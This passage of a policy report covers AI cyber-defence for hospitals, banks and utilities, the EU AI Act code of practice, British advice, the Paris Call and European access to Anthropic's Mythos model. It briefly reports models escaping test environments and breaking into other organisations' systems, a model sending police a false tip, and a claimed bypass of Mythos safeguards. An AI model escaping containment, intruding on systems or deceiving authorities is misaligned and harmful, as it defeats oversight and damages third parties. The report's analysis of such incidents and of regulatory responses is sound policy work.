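The hospital can follow the first four recommendations with its current staff. It may even have a better manual fallback than a large bank, since doctors treated patients before computers, and nobody could process a large bank's daily payments on paper.

The later rows depend on having enough staff. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on watch around the clock takes at least four full-time employees, and about five to cover illness and holidays, which is more than twice the hospital's technical staff.

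Checking the results is just as hard. Suppose the model reports 60 possible flaws at the hospital and each takes three hours to check. If the technicians can spare ten hours a week, the 180 hours of work will take them 18 weeks. The bank has 1,000 possible flaws, or 3,000 hours of work, but 25 analysts can finish in four weeks if each spends 30 hours a week on it. Eighteen weeks is just over four months, the lower end of Haigh's estimate of how far open-weight models trail the frontier. Attackers could therefore have a similar model before the hospital has finished checking its list. The hospital would do better to check the ten possible flaws in internet-facing systems first, which would take three weeks.

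Human approval is also a weaker safeguard when the approver is overloaded. A specialist at the bank can ask why the model suggested changing a firewall rule, but a hospital technician who sees 15 suggestions at the end of a shift may accept them all. The hospital could sensibly limit the model to as many suggestions as someone has time to read.

### Getting tools to small operators

Executive Order 14409 promised tools for hospitals, community banks and utilities, but it is unclear how much help has reached them. GOLD EAGLE could tell them which patches are urgent, and some could get early access to the strongest models as trusted partners.

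AI companies have announced more specific plans. In April, OpenAI proposed giving more defenders access to its models, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). OpenAI recognised that many hospitals, school districts and water utilities could not run such models themselves. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* reports that the company planned to reach them through intermediaries, such as companies that manage security for many small customers.

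An intermediary can save work because its customers often use the same products. Suppose it serves 30 hospitals like the one above, each with 60 possible flaws, and 40 of those are in a patient-records program that all of them use. Working separately, the hospitals would spend a total of 5,400 hours checking these flaws. The intermediary would check the 40 shared flaws once and the other 20 at each hospital, for a total of 640 flaws and 1,920 hours. Five analysts who each spend 32 hours a week on this would finish in 12 weeks.

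But whoever breaks into the intermediary may get into all 30 hospitals. A 2026 report by the security company Guardz, cited by TechInformed, ranks abuse of the remote management tools such intermediaries rely on as the leading threat to customers' computers. A hospital that cannot check the model's work probably cannot check the intermediary's either, so its contract should at least specify who may approve a change and how quickly the intermediary must report a break-in.

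In late August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed an open letter warning that there was little time left to prepare. They asked AI developers to offer infrastructure operators funding, training and hands-on support, and to let defenders use their most capable models during major incidents. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic & 100+ Tech Firms Warn Of Narrowing Window* points out that the signatories did not commit to any amounts or deadlines.

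OpenAI followed a week later with a promise of $1 billion in subsidised access to its security tools, training and technical support, according to CNA's *OpenAI commits $1 billion to cyberdefense effort amid AI safety scrutiny*. The programme starts with US operators such as water utilities, electricity companies, local governments and community banks. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, so dividing the sum among them alone would give each $20,000, mostly in services rather than cash. The training and support may be worth more to a small utility than the model, because they reduce its staff's workload.

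### What the advice is based on

Industry groups want the government to do more for operators. On 17 November, the OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* made 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. OT stands for operational technology, the computers that run machinery. Like the other texts, the paper relies mainly on the judgment of experienced people.

| Text | Main basis |
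|---|---|
| Homeland security framework, 2024 | Advice from the department's board and industry |
| CISA playbook, 2025 | Two exercises with companies and other governments |
| Key practices, October 2026 | Existing incident guidance, NIST's experience of testing models, and comments from a NIST consortium |
| The alliance's guidance | Members' experience |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Investigations of its own incidents |
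| Pendleton and colleagues | A year of research and lessons from earlier technologies |
| OT Cyber Coalition | Four roundtables with nearly 70 participants |

Expert judgement is a reasonable basis for advice on risks this new. Control incidents became a public concern only in the summer of 2026, so nobody could have compared companies that followed the October practices with those that did not. Exercises and investigations are better than opinion alone because they show where a plan or control broke down.

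Some of the individual measures are supported by data. Rapid7's figures on how soon attackers use new flaws support the advice to patch exposed systems quickly. The results of the homeland security department's scanning service are weaker evidence for regular scans, because there was no comparison group. The advice to test patches first has less data behind it and rests on network operators' general experience and a few outages, such as the one at the NSA in November.

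Limiting access needs little statistical support, because an attacker who steals an account that can only read a pump's settings cannot use it to change them. Evidence for human approval and manual fallbacks would have to come from observing real staff under pressure. A hospital could time how long its nurses take to switch to paper charts, or insert a harmful change among the model's suggestions to see whether the technician rejects it.

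OpenAI could use its programme for small operators to measure the effect of training on their security. If more utilities apply than it can train at once, it could randomly choose which start in January and which in July. A scan of both groups in June would show whether the first had fewer unpatched flaws of the kind attackers were already exploiting.

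## The EU code of practice, the UK and the Paris Call

The European Union also negotiated a voluntary text with AI companies, but this one is tied to binding law. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 describes a way to meet duties under the EU's AI Act, which apply whether or not a company signs the code. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that neglect those duties. The United Kingdom has no comparable law and relies on testing, advice and talks with banks. In November 2026, France got six governments and ten companies to endorse a short declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. None of these arrangements guarantees European banks early access to the strongest American models. That access still depends on the developers and the US government.

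### How the code came about

The AI Act of 2024 requires all providers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause large-scale harm, its provider must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. As enacted, the act presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US FRONTIER Act. The AI Act does not specify how to test a model or how many days a company has to report an incident, details that the code was meant to settle.

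The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, organised the drafting. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, safety experts, civil society groups and officials from member states. They commented on drafts, while independent chairs and vice-chairs appointed by the Commission led the writing. The chairs of the safety chapter had worked in industry, research and policymaking, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. This process was closer to NIST's than to NTIA's, in which anyone who attended the meetings could help draft the text.

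The chairs issued three drafts before the final version. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained two commitments for all providers and 16 more for providers of models with systemic risk. The chairs dropped key performance indicators, which would have given outsiders figures to compare, and told participants not to expect them in the final text. They tightened the reporting duties instead. The public can check less as a result, but the AI Office can demand the underlying documents, a power no US agency had over users of the NIST framework.

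The Commission had planned to finish the code in May 2025 but published it on 10 July, which left companies 23 days before the act's duties began to apply.

### Cyber offence in the safety chapter

According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters "seesawed" over which systemic risks to include. The final safety and security chapter names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and cyber offence. Cyber offence covers models that make large, sophisticated attacks easier, for example by automatically finding flaws or writing exploits. A signatory whose model carries systemic risk must consider all four and define the level of each that it would accept. In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic and xAI had no formal cyber threshold in their voluntary frameworks.

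The hypothetical developer whose new model writes exploits much better than its predecessor would go through these steps under the code:

1. It tests the model's cyber abilities before release, normally with help from independent evaluators. Under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), its methods often have to be at least state of the art.
2. It compares the results with the acceptance levels it has set and adds safeguards if the risk is too high. One of the chapter's examples of a safeguard is to let only vetted users have the model at first.
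3. It sends the AI Office a report that explains the tests, the safeguards and the decision to release.
4. It watches how people use the model and reports serious incidents. The first report is due within two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

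A restricted release such as Anthropic's in April 2026 is therefore one way to follow the code. But the chapter does not specify whether a bank, a hospital or a software maker should be among the first users, and no operator has a right to early access.

The reporting deadlines are much tighter than the US agencies' request for notice "as early as feasible". But they start on the day the company learns of its model's involvement, so they would not cover the 72 days in which Anthropic had not noticed that a model had sent a false tip to the police.

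CSET judged that the chapter sets a minimum standard far above industry practice at the time, and could improve safety if enough companies adopted the code. Developers still decide how much risk is acceptable, as they did under the Seoul commitments, but officials can now ask to see their reasoning.

### What a signature gives a company

Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the act either way. If a company signs, the European Commission will focus on whether it keeps to the code, which should mean less paperwork and more predictable supervision. For example, if officials ask how it tested a model for offensive cyber capabilities, a signatory can show that it followed the chapter's steps. A developer that hasn't signed has to persuade the AI Office that its own method meets the act's general wording, and may have to supply more documents. Signing does not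 protect a company that breaks its commitments.

The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Several of the others are small European firms that probably have no model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter does not apply to them for now. xAI signed only that chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the developers whose open-weight models most worry US officials, are not on the list either.

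### Objections from industry and civil society

Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, objected that the code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. He had a point about the detail, since the code's two-day and five-day deadlines are not in the act, but Meta avoided those deadlines by not signing. The objection is stronger if officials come to judge every company by the code, because companies that hadn't signed would then face rules they had never accepted.

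IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reported that other technology companies pressed the Commission to delay enforcement and that it declined. The rules on general-purpose models took effect on schedule. The EU later postponed the act's separate rules on high-risk uses of AI by 16 months, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

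In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which both campaign against corporate lobbying, objected that model developers had their own workshops with the chairs drafting the code, while other participants had far less chance to speak. The Commission had a practical reason for the workshops, since developers knew best which tests they could run. But the workshops also gave the companies that the code would bind an extra opportunity to argue for lighter duties.

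Rights groups also objected to the content. Early drafts treated violations of fundamental rights as one of the main systemic risks. In the final version, as the Dutch group ALLAI (2025) explains, fundamental rights are on a longer list that companies consult when looking for possible risks, while the four risks singled out in the appendix need particular attention. A company can therefore decide that its model poses no systemic risk to rights and look no further into it, but it must always assess cyber offence. The change suited developers, but their lobbying may not have caused it, since the chairs may have thought such harms were too hard to trace to a single model.

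### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties took effect in 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 30 per cent of its turnover.

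| Power over providers | Known use by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | Requests in August and October |
| Get access to a model and evaluate it | None announced |
| Order changes or safeguards | None announced |
| Restrict a model in the EU | None announced |
| Impose a fine | None announced |

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) gives the date as 29 August. One set of requests asked leading developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

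In October, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. The act may not cover these incidents, because it contains exemptions for research and some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the office would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model got out and affected the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says this broad reading could set off the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

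If the official is right, a model counts as research while it stays inside its test network but becomes subject to the act if it reaches a company's server, even though the developer did not plan it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who made another argument, that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research. They expected the Commission to open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027. On the record, a spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

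The office has few people for such cases, having begun enforcement with a team of 36, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the office can also call on a panel of 60 independent scientists and has opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models. A tip from an engineer who knows that a developer skipped a test may help a small team more than another questionnaire would.

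### British testing and advice

In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the models that developers agree to share with it, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises defenders, and financial authorities tell banks and insurers how that advice fits existing rules.

This arrangement produced a public warning within eight days of Anthropic announcing Claude Mythos Preview. On 15 April 2026, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall and Security Minister Dan Jarvis published an open letter to businesses. It cited AISI's finding that the model was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any the institute had tested, according to Reuters' *ECB to quiz bankers about risks of Anthropic's new AI model*. Any company could read the letter, whereas American banks outside the Treasury's private meeting had to rely on press reports.

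In May, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a joint statement with more specific advice. They told firms that frontier models already exceeded a skilled practitioner's abilities, at greater speed and lower cost. They advised banks to make sure their directors understand the risk, take account of unsupported systems when setting budgets and check whether they have suitable insurance. They also said banks should be able to sort and fix many flaws at once, including those in open-source software and suppliers' products, and recover quickly from an attack.

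The authorities added that the statement created no new expectations and that they would keep working with industry through the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, where financial firms and officials prepare for disruptions. On 14 May, the group held a webinar on reducing the risks from frontier AI. The statement refers firms to the NCSC for technical guidance. The British process has led to published test results and several advisory documents, but there are no public figures on whether banks now patch faster.

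The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, went further on 7 July, giving them until 31 October to submit plans for countering AI-enabled attacks. Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026) connects the demand to an existing EU law on banks' digital resilience. The ECB had heard the banks' views in the spring, and it postponed a separate survey of their technology to free up staff. Canepa's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences* reports that Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey called the ECB's warning sensible but said his own approach was "not about issuing edicts". He preferred to bring people together to share what they knew about vulnerabilities.

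A deadline gives supervisors plans they can compare, and the ECB intends to share what it learns from them. The deadline may also lead banks to write what they think a supervisor wants to read. Bailey's method could reveal weaknesses that a bank would hesitate to put in a formal plan, but it gives outsiders no date on which to ask what it achieved.

### The Paris Call of 9 November 2026

President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 participants, many of them by video, for the talks that ended with the Paris Call. Most of the leaders who took part signed it, but several did not.

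| | Signed | Took part without signing | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway | Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom, United States | China |
| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia | | Google, Meta |

Four research and civil society organisations also signed, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the talks. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* notes that the list of participants included no official EU representative, although the EU enforces the only binding rules that most of these companies face.

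ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the promises. Governments, developers and researchers will set up a common framework for evaluating advanced models, with particular attention to cybersecurity, weapons and loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Developers will disclose known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate their models, and be able to interrupt a model's operation. Governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

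The public repository could be the most useful of these. If AISI and a French laboratory tested the same model and published their results in the same format, a bank in Oslo could compare them without access to the model. But someone has to decide which results are too sensitive to publish. A test that shows a model breaking into hospital equipment would help both hospitals and attackers, so the results that matter most for cyber defence may never reach the repository.

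Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or penalties in the French presidency's account. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* adds that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments. The signatories agreed only to study a new mechanism for international cooperation, and no bank, utility or hospital signed.

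Seven of the ten companies had already signed the EU code, which includes stricter versions of several of these promises. The Paris Call adds most for the other three, Hugging Face, Sakana AI and Synthesia, and for users outside the EU. The Japanese and British governments did not join, even though Sakana AI is Japanese and Synthesia is British. Their reasons are not public. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that countries might monitor models in different ways, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to take up AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. New signatories can still join.

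### A European bank and an American model

To use Claude Mythos, European banks and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to wait for decisions by Anthropic and then by the US government. Neither the EU code nor the Paris Call would have helped a euro area bank that wanted to search its own systems with the model in the spring of 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Access for Europeans |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to selected partners, at first American ones |
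| 21 April | Sources expect European banks to get access within days or weeks |
| By 19 May | The US government reportedly intervenes on national security grounds |
| Early June | Anthropic offers ENISA access |
| 12 June | US export controls cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The US government lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The US government lifts the controls |
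| 7 July | Euro area banks still have no access to Mythos |
| 10 September | The Commission confirms that ENISA has Mythos 5 |

American banks had access to Anthropic's Mythos model before European banks did. Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* cites a source saying that Bank of America had been in Anthropic's programme since its launch, and other US banks joined within two weeks. Germany's central bank president, Joachim Nagel, wanted all relevant institutions to have the model to keep competition fair. His colleague Michael Theurer, who supervises banks, urged European governments to approach the company, "or rather the United States", according to The Next Web's *Europe's finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model*.

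After the reported American intervention, European banks were to get a briefing instead. Payment Expert (2026) reported that Anthropic would explain the threats to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities that Bailey also chairs. Suppose a bank in Frankfurt runs its payments on a program its staff wrote 20 years ago. A briefing can warn the bank that models combine small flaws into serious attacks, but it won't show the bank where the flaws in its program are. None of the American partners will look for them either, because only the bank uses the program.

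By July, the ECB was asking this bank for a plan to defend itself against Mythos and similar models, which the bank could not try. It could still have used public models to search the payments program, though Epoch AI's review suggests that the bank's staff would have had more false alarms to check.

ENISA's wait for access also depended heavily on the developer. The Next Web reports that the agency got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. It got a Mythos model only five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. The export controls explain less than three weeks of that delay. Negotiations over terms for secure access took up part of the rest, and were still going on in June, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*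 reports that Anthropic already had a newer version, 5.1, when ENISA got Mythos 5, and that the agency did not receive it. Five months is within Haigh's estimate of how long open-weight models take to catch up, so attackers may by then have been close to having a model as strong as Mythos Preview.

Political pressure may have helped, though nobody has said whether it influenced Anthropic. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA to get access, and the Commission said it would secure access to Mythos if needed once its powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The AI Act lets the Commission examine a model to check that its provider obeys the law, but it doesn't give banks the right to use one for defence. A developer that received a Commission order while US export controls were in force could not obey both governments.

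The American government had its own reasons for caution. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official said that another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards on Mythos, and that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. But a ban on all foreigners also excludes people who would report such weaknesses. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out allies and foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence that governments would need in a shared crisis. CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor* says that China had reportedly gained access to Mythos anyway.

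At the G7 summit in June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed privileged access for "trusted partners" abroad. That could protect an approved bank from a sudden cut-off, but the bank's access would then depend on its country's relations with Washington. Some governments would rather have their own models. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, counts about 135 publicly funded AI projects in 46 countries. He also quotes the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, who called the June cut-off "another wake-up call". Even a well-funded project would need time to produce a model as capable as Mythos, and the bank in Frankfurt has to repair its payments program before then.
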